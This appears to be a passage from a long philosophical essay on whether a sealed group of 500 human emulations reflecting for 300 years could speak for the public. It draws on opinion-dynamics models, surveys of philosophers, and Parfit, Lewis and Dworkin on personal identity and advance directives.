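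The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, objected that some old software becomes more flexible with every update. The core of the Linux operating system had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and he thought it was thousands of times more flexible than the original. This is possible partly because programmers divide the code into modules, so that a fault in the sound code, for example, affects only a small part of the system. Lemire thinks the brain is modular in a similar way, and that much of the inflexibility of old age comes from physical damage, which an artificial mind would avoid. Hanson replied that systems like Linux grow large and old because their core architecture doesn't change. He argued that they do well while the problem they solve stays the same, but that a different enough problem still forces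 programmers to start from scratch.

In the comments in *Can you think of exceptions?*, one reader pointed out that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, although their tasks never change, so brains don't need a special theory to explain their decline. Another mentioned the old observation that scientific paradigms die out only with the scientists who hold them, which looks more like stubbornness than decay. That example is only weak support for Hanson, because old scientists have ageing brains and reputations to protect as well as long experience. Nobody has observed a mind that gained centuries of experience without ageing, so the human evidence can't separate the effects of experience from those of ageing.

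Even if Hanson is right, he is mainly describing emulations that have to compete for work, and the successors have no younger rivals. The successors could be too set in their ways to learn a new profession and still be able to weigh arguments about the future. But rigidity would limit what they could gain from more time. If a person's deepest values are part of the mind's architecture, they would be the hardest things to change, so a rigid successor might keep the original's values, including any that better arguments should have overturned. If minds hardened after about a century, the remaining 200 years would add little, and the organisers could collect much the same conclusions after 37 days instead of 110.

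## Whether a closed group would agree, drift or stay divided

People also change their minds because of the people around them, and in a sealed world the 500 emulations would have only one another to argue with, teach, befriend and fall out with for 300 years. By the end, each member's view on settling the stars could depend on nearly everyone else's. Their 500 answers would then give the organisers much less evidence than 500 independent answers would.

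### One result out of many

A poll becomes more accurate as it grows because each new person adds separate information. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) describes this "wisdom of crowds" as the gain in accuracy from pooling many independent estimates. If 500 people each guess the weight of an ox in private, their errors mostly cancel. But if they all hear a confident farmer's guess first, they may share the farmer's error, and asking more people won't remove it.

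Even a weak correlation between members' views makes a large group's average answer much less precise. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' final views across many imagined repetitions of the whole deliberation, the average of 500 members' answers is only as precise as the average of 500 / (1 + 499ρ) independent answers. That is about 83 independent answers if ρ is 0.01, and about 10 if ρ is 0.1.

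The organisers can't work out ρ from a single deliberation. Suppose all 500 successors end up in favour of settlement. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(1 × 0 / 500), which is zero. But if the best speaker had taken the other side in the twelfth year, all 500 might have ended up against it. A process is path-dependent when early accidents can affect its final result in this way, and one assembly is then a single draw from the results the same 500 people could have produced.

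### Averaging one another's views

How much we can learn from one deliberation depends on how its participants influence one another. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's.

Suppose Dora rates a proposal 9 out of 10 and Emil rates it 2. Each time they talk, Dora gives 80 percent of the weight to her own view and 20 percent to Emil's, while Emil weights the two equally. After one conversation, Dora is at 7.6 and Emil at 5.5. After two, they are at about 7.2 and 6.6, and they eventually converge on 7. This is above 5.5, the midpoint of their original ratings, because Dora gives Emil's view less weight than he gives hers, so she has five-sevenths of the influence on the result.

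The same thing happens in a larger group, provided that everyone hears everyone else at least indirectly. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, prove that the members always reach a consensus, and that it is a weighted average of their starting views:

Consensus = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₅₀₀y₅₀₀

Here y is a member's starting view and w is that member's share of the influence, with the shares adding up to 1. If the members are a random sample, the consensus estimates the public's average starting view as precisely as a simple average of 1/Σw² people would. This number, the effective sample size, is 500 if everyone has equal influence.

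Now suppose that five of the 500 each hold 10 percent of the influence and the other 495 share the remaining half equally. Then Σw² is 5 × 0.1² plus 495 × (0.5/495)², or about 0.0505, and the effective sample size is about 20. If 60 percent of the public is in favour at the start, the margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points to about 22. Although the organisers drew 500 people by lot, the result depends heavily on which five became popular.

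According to *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025), people in this model gain influence by being listened to, especially by others who are influential themselves. A large group can still make accurate estimates if influence is spread widely. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a result by the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, who studied groups trying to estimate some true quantity. When people weight all their contacts equally, the group's estimate approaches the truth as the group grows, as long as no member has too many connections. This result is less helpful for deciding what humanity should value, because people disagree about whether that question has a true answer.

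Equal influence would also make the exercise rather pointless, because the consensus would be the average of the starting views, which the organisers could have calculated on the first day. The successors would differ from the public only in that they no longer disagreed with one another.

### Copying at random

In each round of the voter model, everyone picks someone at random from among their contacts and themselves, and adopts that person's view rather than compromising. Mossel and Tamuz show that the group always ends up unanimous. If everyone is equally influential, an opinion that 30 percent hold at the start has a 30 percent chance of becoming everyone's view.

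If 60 percent of the emulations favour settlement on the first day, there is a 60 percent chance that all of them will end up in favour and a 40 percent chance that all will end up against. Average support over many repetitions would be 60 percent, so the process is fair to both sides before it starts. But any single deliberation ends at either 100 percent or zero, at least 40 points from where the public started. The final view is one that a single member held at the beginning and others passed on, so the effective sample size is one, the same as if the organisers had asked one randomly chosen citizen.

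Geneticists use a related model for traits that neither help nor harm an organism. In *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, Blythe and McKane describe a population of fixed size in which each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the previous one. For the emulations, a generation is a round in which everyone copies a random member of the group, possibly themselves.

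We can measure diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen members disagree. In a group of 500, there is a 1 in 500 chance that both have just copied the same person and so agree. Otherwise they have copied two different people, and are as likely to disagree as any pair was in the previous round. Expected diversity therefore shrinks by 1/500 of its value each round, and after 1,000 rounds about 13.5 percent of it remains (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). This is an average over many repetitions, some of which will already be unanimous while others are still divided.

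How much diversity would survive 300 years depends on how often people copy one another and on the size of the group.

| Group size | Copying once a year | Copying four times a year | Copying every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 500 | 55% | 9% | 0.07% |
| 5,000 | 94% | 79% | 49% |

Copying more people would therefore help preserve the group's diversity of views, although it would not narrow the gap between the public's present and considered views. *Population Genetics of Identity By Descent* (Palamara, 2014) covers the same effect in genetics, where small populations lose diversity fastest.

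*Stochasticity in cultural evolution* recounts how the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman adapted this model to culture, allowing people to learn from teachers and peers as well as from parents. Language plausibly fits the adapted model, since speakers pick up vowel sounds without weighing reasons for choosing one over another. When new dialects form, one variant sometimes takes over within about a human generation, and Blythe and McKane think chance alone might explain this.

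People rarely pick up moral views as casually as they pick up a way of pronouncing vowels. But they may come close when the arguments seem evenly balanced, or when a question is so technical that most members of the group just follow a friend who has studied it.

### What prevents unanimity by chance

Mossel and Tamuz warn that models like these are at most allegories for real life. One reason for caution is that small changes to the rules can give very different results. In one of their variants, everyone starts with a strong opinion. When two people with strong opposing opinions meet, both keep their views but hold them weakly, and anyone with a strong opinion can convert a weak opponent. If the emulations start split 300 to 200, all 200 in the minority eventually become weak, as do 200 in the majority. The 100 who still hold the majority view strongly then convert the minority. The initial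 majority is certain to win, whereas under random copying it had only a 60 percent chance.

Lasting attachment to first views can prevent consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a model in which the influences that shaped a person's first opinion keep affecting them in every later round. Suppose Dora and Emil each give a fifth of the weight to their original view and divide the rest as before. They settle at about 7.5 and 5.7, and further conversation brings them no closer. DeGroot's consensus is the limiting case as the weight on the original influences goes to zero. The settled dispositions that surveys find on many social questions could therefore keep the successors divided for centuries, though they would do less to hold their views in place on a new question such as settling the stars.

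People may also ignore anyone whose opinions are too far from their own. Modellers call this bounded confidence, and teaching notes from the Cultural Evolution Society represent it as a threshold beyond which two people don't influence each other. Suppose the threshold is two points, and the emulations start in two camps, one between 7 and 9 and the other between 1 and 3. Each camp will reach its own consensus without ever influencing the other. Ignoring distant opinions would therefore preserve the public's original division better than open-minded discussion would. But a few members with views in between could connect the camps and eventually bring everyone together.

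Reasons can also stop drift by pushing people in a particular direction, whoever they meet. Suppose the emulations go on copying one another, but in each round 2 percent of supporters also discover a convincing objection to settlement, and 1 percent of opponents discover a convincing argument for it. Expected support then moves towards one-third, whether it starts at 60 percent or 90. From 60, it would be about 35 percent after 100 rounds. Chance would still matter. In a group of 500, a single deliberation could easily end with support anywhere between about 18 and 50 percent. But a small minority view's initial support would no longer give it a fixed chance of taking over.

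Perfectly rational members would go further and share everything they knew. In a model that Mossel and Tamuz analyse, each person has some private evidence about a yes-or-no question and can see how probable their contacts think each answer is. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer, everyone ends up with the belief they would have had after seeing all the evidence. One member with decisive evidence could then rightly persuade 499 others.

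Without that condition, even rational people can agree without learning anything from each other. Imagine that Dora and Emil each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Each thinks the chance is 50 percent. They tell each other this and agree, but they would learn nothing more however often they repeated it. If either had said "mine is heads", the other would have known the answer immediately. Deliberators who share only their conclusions can miss something they would discover by sharing their reasons.

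Real groups probably combine all these processes, though a weekend of deliberative polling brought members' views only slightly closer together.

### The case against expecting agreement

MacAskill, who defended the long reflection in 2022, has since argued that reflection may not lead people to agree. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse consider whether most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They conclude that this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

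Optimists can point out that almost everyone already values health, wealth and autonomy, and that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that goods like health are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement on them doesn't show that people have the same ultimate aims. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied can both support a new hospital. But with advanced technology, the first might try to create minds in undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

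Some of today's agreement may also come from conformity. The Mormon Church was under heavy pressure from the American government when it gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The essay adds that people seem close together partly because they have done so little reflecting. It compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

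Moral progress is another argument for convergence. Over the last few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women, and perhaps wiser people would continue in that direction. But Forethought lists other explanations for this trend, such as which countries happened to industrialise first and win wars, or the economic advantages of liberal values in industrial societies. Much past progress also came from oppressed groups who protested on their own behalf, which chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do.

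A third hope is that better reasoning will remove the mistakes that make people disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it would remove many of them, but their main reply is that agreement isn't assured whether or not there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, careful reasoners may well find them, but the truths could seem so alien that people would not want to act on them. If there aren't, nothing ensures that people with different starting points will reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these open choices "free parameters". People would also have to decide how to reflect, for example how far to trust their first intuitions when a simpler theory contradicts them.

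*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill's essay assumes without argument that people would reach correct moral views, if there are any, through reflection. People might learn more from experience, or from caring for someone.

The essay also sets a very high standard for agreement. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so two people who agree about nearly everything can still count as failing to converge. The successors could still be useful if they met a much lower standard. For example, they might disagree forever about which experiences are best but all agree that nobody should launch a ship before Earth can enforce a ban on slavery.

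The essay's walkers move independently, while the emulations would talk every day. The emulations could become unanimous by averaging their views or copying one another, even if they would have reached different conclusions alone. Two groups that started from the same 500 people might then each settle on a different view.

### Philosophers as a test

Academic philosophers come closest to reflecting for a living. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 of them answered questions about their views and could choose more than one answer.

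| Question | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary cases? | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
| Would you enter a machine that gave you any experiences you liked? | No 77%, yes 13% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |

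(The figure for not eating meat combines vegetarians and vegans.)

Most philosophers think there is a moral truth to find, but they are divided almost evenly over which general theory describes it. They agree more on some practical questions, which fits the idea that people with different theories can support the same decision.

The survey went to 7,685 philosophers. A profession of that size accumulates 150,000 person-years in under 20 years, as much time as the 500 successors would have in total. But philosophers spend much of their time teaching, and none has had 300 years to develop a single line of thought. They also have professional reasons to disagree, since a paper that endorses the accepted view is hard to publish. Only 23 percent of those invited completed the survey.

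Experiments on question order give more reason to doubt that reflection will converge. Participants judge cases in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person, either by diverting the vehicle onto a side track or by pushing someone into its path. Their judgments depend on which case they see first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found effects of about the same size in philosophers and non-philosophers. The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to an end as worse than causing a death as a side effect.

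If this happened among the emulations, the chance order in which they considered cases could shape a principle, which they might then use to settle hundreds of other cases. The first case would still influence them long after everyone had forgotten which one it was. However, the effect on principles was inconsistent, as the order of cases about harmful actions and omissions did not affect philosophers' views on the related principle.

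Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tried to remove the bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and told half of the participants to consider other versions of each case before answering. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had a stable opinion. Describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths changed philosophers' answers as much as other people's.

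The enforced pause for reflection lasted only 15 seconds, so the result is very weak evidence about 300 years of reflection. The results for experts are more relevant, because some of them had presumably thought about such cases for years. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies confirmed the order effects, but researchers had tested so few other biases in moral philosophers that the wider question of their expertise remained open. In a large group, such biases might cancel out if members met the cases in different orders, but they would not if the organisers gave everybody the same reading list.

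### Running the same 500 again

A deliberation among emulations could be rerun independently from the same saved copies, which is impossible with an ordinary citizens' assembly. With 20 times as many computers, 20 reruns could take place side by side in the same 110 days, though they would also create 10,000 people whom someone would have to look after.

The organisers would have to make the runs slightly different, because a computer given exactly the same starting state and inputs can repeat the same 300 years word for word. Changing who sits next to whom on the first evening might be enough. Larger changes, such as a new library, would alter the conditions of the deliberation and so test something else.

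Each process would leave a different pattern. Suppose that support for settlement starts at 60 percent.

| What drives change | Within one run | Across 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with equal influence | Everyone reaches the same moderate level of support | The same level each time |
| Random copying | Unanimity | About 12 runs in favour and 8 against |
| Attachment to first views | Lasting division | Much the same division each time |
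| A decisive reason | Near-unanimity | The same side each time, possibly the initial minority's |

Agreement across runs suggests that reasons or shared dispositions produced it, while scatter suggests drift. But the strength of this evidence depends on how opinion was divided at the start. If 60 percent began in favour, the chance that all 20 runs would end in favour under random copying is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. For five runs it is about 8 percent, so five would not be enough. If 95 percent began in favour, all 20 runs would end that way by luck more than a third of the time. The most informative result would be for every run to end on the side that began as the minority.

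Even 20 runs might agree only because the same five people charmed everyone each time, since every run starts from the same saved copies. To rule this out, the organisers would also need to copy new random samples of the public. If five members usually gained half the influence, results from different samples would vary by about 20 points either way, even if reruns of each sample agreed closely.

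If 12 runs ended in favour and 8 against, that would show that there is no single view these 500 people would reach after 300 years. The organisers could truthfully report only how often each conclusion occurred. Anyone who ran the process once and published the result would be presenting a chance outcome as a finding about the group.

Even close agreement would not prove that the conclusion was correct. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) simulated what happens when people reliably alter what they learn in the same direction, a process called convergent transformation. The simulated traditions became stable without accurate copying, and the process needs no intelligence or insight. For example, when Hawaiian speakers borrow English words, they turn "t", "d", "s" and "g" all into "k", because that fits the sounds of their language. Separate groups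 of Hawaiian speakers would probably make the same changes, but their agreement would not show that "k" is the correct sound.

Acerbi and colleagues also found that selective copying and convergent transformation leave different traces in a population's records. The organisers could look for similar traces in the logs. If members mostly adopted the exact views of particular friends, copying would be the more likely explanation. If they moved in the same direction whoever they had talked to, the cause was probably something they shared, though that could be either a good argument or a bias.

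Forethought similarly argues that modern people naturally think values have improved over time because the same history produced the values by which they judge. The successors in all 20 runs would likewise approve of the changes that had made them who they were. They would also share an emulation's self-interest. The organisers could test for this by promising some groups a return to biological bodies afterwards. But reruns can't reveal a bias that every human mind has in every setting, because it would push every run the same way.

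## Whether the person who comes out can speak for the person who went in

If the organisers ran the deliberation 20 times, each original would have 20 successors. Suppose one original is Ruth, a bus driver who was 40 when the technicians copied her. Her successors would all have started with her childhood memories, but they might end up with several different views on settling the stars. They can't all be Ruth, because they are 20 separate people and the original Ruth is still alive.

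Running the copy only once wouldn't make the successor Ruth either. Ruth and the successor would still be two people, and one could fall ill without the other noticing. But both would have developed from the woman who was scanned. Is the successor that woman at a later time, a close relative of hers, or a stranger who shares her past?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit set out a view on which a later person is the same as an earlier one if their minds are continuous in the right way and nobody else's mind is also continuous with the earlier person's. On this view, Ruth's successor could have counted as the same person if Ruth had died in the scanner, but it can't because she survived. Yet the successor's mind could be exactly the same in both cases, including its memories and its concern for Ruth's children. Parfit concluded from cases like this that the psychological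 relations themselves are what matter, not identity.

### Direct links and overlapping chains

Parfit defines psychological connectedness as the holding of direct links between a person at two times. Someone may remember an earlier experience, carry out an earlier intention, or still have the same belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, since there can be many of these links or few. Parfit calls it strong if the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number nearly everyone has.

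Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. You may remember nothing of a particular Tuesday 20 years ago, but if you remembered much of it on Wednesday, much of Wednesday on Thursday, and so on to today, the chain connects you to the person you were that Tuesday.

The chain connecting the woman in the scanner to her successor can survive after almost all the direct links between them have gone. Suppose an emulation loses one in 10,000 of its original links each day, and every link is equally likely to go. From one day to the next it keeps 99.99 percent of them, far more than Parfit requires. It still has about 96 percent of the original links after a year and about 48 percent after 20 years. After 300 years it has fewer than one in 50,000, although the chain has never broken.

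Real minds lose some things faster than others, and some of a person's character may be fixed. An emulation might also keep recordings of its early life, but these could replace only the links to the past that memory provides. A successor who could replay Ruth's wedding in every detail might have none of the hopes she had that day.

Parfit imagined people who reproduce by dividing in two, like amoebae. Eve divides into two people who both seem to remember her life, each of them divides in turn, and the fiftieth person down the line is Quinquagesima. An unbroken chain connects her to Eve, and she has inherited general abilities such as speaking and swimming, but she may have none of the memories, ambitions or traits that distinguished Eve from her neighbours. Similarly, a successor's fluent English wouldn't be evidence that it still had anything that distinguished Ruth from other people.

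Parfit thought the chain was clearly not all that matters, since most of us would deeply regret losing all our memories or ceasing to love everyone we now love, however gradually it happened. But he would have welcomed some losses, such as hypnosis removing his laziness, untidiness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction. On his view, the value of your relation to a later person depends both on how closely you are connected and on what you think of that person's features. Ruth might be pleased that her successor had lost her quick temper but horrified that it had stopped caring about her children, and a simple count of surviving links would treat the two changes alike.

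### Methuselah

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that a long enough life would contain more than one person. His example in *Survival and Identity* (1976) was Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. Methuselah changes so gradually that no birthday brings a noticeable break, but at 900 he has none of the memories, interests or traits he had at 24. Lewis wanted it to be literally true that Methuselah "will be a different person after one and one half centuries or so" (quoted in the book *Personal Identity*).

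Lewis built his theory from stages, which are brief slices of a life. As NYU's *Lewis* (2001) explains it, a person is a collection of stages that all have the right mental relations to one another and that isn't part of any larger such collection. Suppose those relations last for exactly 150 years. Then one person in the life of Ruth's successor lasts from birth to age 150, another from 1 to 151, and so on, with countless others in between. When the successor reports at 340, every person who shares that day began at age 190 or later, at least 150 years into the reflection. So nobody who addresses the public would have sat in the scanner.

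One drawback of the theory, as *Personal Identity* shows, is that two people must sometimes be in the same place, thinking the same thoughts. It seems undeniable that the same person is present from one year of Methuselah's life to the next. If the person at the start of his life and the person at the end are different, they or others in between must have overlapped at some point.

Copying makes the theory stranger still. Lewis held that when someone divides in two, there were two people all along who shared a life up to the division. If the technicians run one copy of Ruth, two people went to the scanning centre in her body, and if they run 20 copies, at least 21 did. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objected that this counts an apparently ordinary person as two people only because of what happens later.

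*Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) contrasts Lewis's view with the more common one, that a future person can be you without having any direct link to you. On the more common view, Methuselah would be one man who changed a great deal.

Parfit thought the choice between these descriptions mattered less than the facts underneath. Connectedness also weakens over ordinary lives, so we can see that it differs from identity without the example of Methuselah. He argued that people are not irrational if they care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes and ideals will survive into it. That future will be just as much their own, but the relation that matters will hold to a lesser degree.

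Some questions about identity may also have no answer. Parfit described a club that stops meeting. Later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the original club had no rule about restarting, there may be no answer to whether the two are the same club, even if we know everything that happened. Likewise, if we knew exactly which of Ruth's memories, intentions and values her successor still had, asking whether it was "really" the woman in the scanner might tell us nothing more.

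### The Russian nobleman

Parfit suggested that people who lived for many centuries could use "I" for the part of their life they were closely connected to, and call the rest "an earlier self". Historians similarly divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England. Parfit thought this way of talking could be useful in ordinary lives too, and his main example is about who may speak for a man who has changed.

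Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as somebody else. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

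Normally, someone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists, and that his middle-aged successor cannot release her from it.

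In *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), the philosopher Simon Beck raises several problems for this reading. If a promise can bind only the self who makes it, the young man had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has also lived through those 20 years, so perhaps a different self made her promise and she is no longer bound by it. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects. Beck argues that she made her promise to the whole man, so he should keep some right to release her. He also suggests that if a change of ideals is like a death, she is now the young man's widow and no longer holds the power of consent that the document gave to his wife.

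Parfit had a partial answer to the first problem. Some people believe that children inherit their parents' commitments, and they could believe that later selves do too. But he accepted that most of us don't think our promises bind our children.

We can also read the story as about one man who decided in advance how much power he would have later. Someone who puts money into an irrevocable trust and later asks for it back is still the same person, but has given up the right to it. This reading avoids Beck's puzzles about widows, though it leaves open whether people should be able to restrict their own future choices so severely.

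Suppose a second nobleman expects age to make him wiser, and tells his wife to do whatever he decides at 50. His ideals then fade in exactly the same way as the first nobleman's. Both men are equally connected to their younger selves, so the degree of connectedness can't explain why only the second has his younger self's permission to decide about the land.

Before she entered the scanner, Ruth might have written that she would trust whatever her copy concluded, or that everyone should ignore the copy if it stopped caring about her children.

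### Wishes written before dementia

Hospitals face a real version of this conflict. In an advance directive, people state what medical care they want if they later become unable to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the hard case of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student had described as "one of the happiest people I have known". As Bae (2018) recounts in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

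Dworkin would have followed the directive. He thought the earlier Margo had convictions about what made her life worthwhile, and that the present Margo could no longer form or revise any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that on views like his, the earlier self has authority because of her superior capacities. Present wishes lose their authority only when a person can no longer act from conviction or a sense of self at all. Being unable to follow a complicated medical choice isn't enough.

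The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the doctors' patient is the present Margo, who enjoys her life and no longer cares about the directive. She also doubted that healthy people know enough about living with dementia to make a well-informed choice years in advance.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, agreed with much of Dworkin's argument but argued that people with dementia can still have the kind of interests he thought most important. In the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease, a woman may still value her family and want to help others, but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska held that in that case the woman's present values should guide her care, and whoever decides for her should help put them into practice.

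Most of this debate could continue unchanged even if everyone agreed that Margo was the same person throughout, because Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska disagree about which of her wishes should count.

In the successors' case, the later self is the more capable one. Someone might therefore borrow Dworkin's reasoning and put Ruth's successor in charge of Ruth. But Dworkin lets one self overrule another only when the other can no longer run her own life, and Ruth holds down a job and votes. Having a much cleverer relative doesn't make her incompetent. Jaworska's threshold is easier to meet than Dworkin's, so Ruth is even further above it. (Whether Ruth has some other reason to accept what a wiser version of her would think is a separate question.)

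Medical ethics does have a model for speaking for someone else, called substituted judgment, in which a surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have decided. The surrogate is often a spouse or adult child, and nobody expects them to be the patient. They need to know what the patient values and go by that instead of their own opinion. Ruth's successor might be good at knowing what she valued, since it once had the same values, but to go by them it would have to set aside 300 years of its own thinking. If asked what Ruth would want, it might have to answer "to settle the stars", even though it now thought that would be a terrible mistake.

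### Choosing for someone with different values

Ruth may also have known too little to give her copy sensible instructions. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that people can't properly imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. Its examples include having a first child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. If all your friends have become vampires and recommend it, their enthusiasm is a poor guide, because the change itself may have made them like it. You can't work out how much you would enjoy the new life, and it is unclear whether you should judge it by your present values or the ones you would acquire.

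Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That might be a good way for Ruth to decide whether to enter the scanner, but it helps much less in deciding how much power the successors should have. Ruth could be very curious about what she would think after 300 years and still not want anyone to act on it.

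In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed that people whose values will change should take a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves value each option. Suppose Ruth at 40 rates settling the stars 8 out of 10 and waiting 4, while her successor rates settling 2 and waiting 6.

| Weight for Ruth at 40 | Weight for her successor | Settling | Waiting |
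|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 12% (in proportion to years lived) | 88% | 2.7 | 5.8 |

The result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew spends much of the book on how to set them. If the weights followed connectedness, a successor with few surviving links to Ruth would get hardly any weight. The calculation also assumes that a score of 6 means the same to Ruth and her successor, which may not be true after 300 years.

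Even with perfect weights, the method would not fit Ruth very well, because Pettigrew wrote about people who will live through the changes themselves. The successor is a later self of Ruth as she was in the scanner, but the Ruth who drives the bus today will never become it. So she could weight all her future selves equally without giving the successor any weight.

### Being someone and representing them

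A lawyer can represent Ruth without being Ruth or thinking like her. Ruth hires the lawyer, explains what she wants, and can dismiss the lawyer. Parfit made a similar point about someone who is about to divide in two. Even if this person will be neither of the resulting people, one of them could act on his behalf by finishing the book he was writing.

Being the same person does not give someone the right to speak for their earlier self. A politician who loses her seat is still the same person, but she no longer represents her town. Similarly, suppose Ruth is 40 and a time traveller brings back a ballot paper that she will fill in at 60. This year's vote belongs to her at 40, so officials couldn't count the ballot, even though the same person filled it in and may know far better at 60 which party she should have supported.

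So even a full account of how Ruth's successor is related to her would not settle whether it may speak for her. We would also need to know what she agreed to, and whether the successor was trying to serve her values or its own. Connectedness is useful evidence on the last point, because a successor that still shares most of Ruth's concerns is more likely to understand them and take them seriously. If most of that connectedness is gone, Ruth has more reason to check the successor's conclusions before she relies on them.

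Even if each successor is still the same person as the original, that would at most show that the successors can speak for the people who were scanned. The technicians copied 500 of the country's forty million adults, or one in 80,000. Clara was not in the sample, so it makes little difference to her whether Ruth's successor is still Ruth. Lafont's objection also applies to ordinary deliberative polls, whose members are certainly the same people on Sunday as they were on Friday.

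The identity debate matters more for the counterfactual claim that the successors show what the public would think after the same deliberation. The successors don't have to be the originals for this claim to hold, because a random sample of copies can still show how other people's copies would have turned out. But the claim does depend on members of the public still existing after 300 years of deliberation. On the common view that continuity is enough for a person to survive, they would. If Lewis was right, no member of the public could last that long, and the successors could show only what later people would think in minds that had once belonged to the public. Ruth might find their conclusions as interesting as the opinions of her descendants in the twenty-fourth century, but she would have no reason to call those conclusions hers.

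## Whether people are bound by what they would think after ideal reflection

Ruth might not mind that her successor is no longer her, as long as it is right. Suppose its 300 years of reflection went as well as they could. The successor stayed sane, studied everything relevant and corrected its own mistakes, and it now believes that settling the stars would be a disaster. Ruth has listened to its arguments and still favours settling them. She never asked it to decide for her, but it may be the wisest version of her that could exist.

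According to one family of theories, that could be enough to make Ruth mistaken. On these theories, what is good for a person, or what they should value, depends on what their idealized self would want, meaning the person they would be with full information and unlimited time to reason well.

### A better-informed adviser

It is easy to accept a modest version of the idea, that people's desires can be a poor guide to what is good for them when they lack information. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. Likewise, someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from trying some.

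In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. For example, a teenager's wish to be a surgeon might not survive a detailed picture of the training and the nights on call.

In 1986, Peter Railton refined this idea by asking what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual situation, rather than what it would want for itself. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, whether or not the informed Lonnie was thirsty himself.

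The two questions can have very different answers after 300 years. Ruth's successor might love a kind of music that takes 80 years to appreciate. It would want to go to concerts of that music, but it wouldn't want Ruth to go. The organisers of the project asked the 500 what humanity should value, which invites them to report what they now want. To get advice in Railton's sense, the organisers would have to ask what the successors want for people who live about 80 years and have jobs.

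Brandt and Railton were also writing about what is good for one person. Their theories might give Ruth's successor some authority over what is good for Ruth, but settling the stars would affect everyone, including Clara, who has no successor. At most, Clara can learn from the sample how a successor of hers would probably have voted.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

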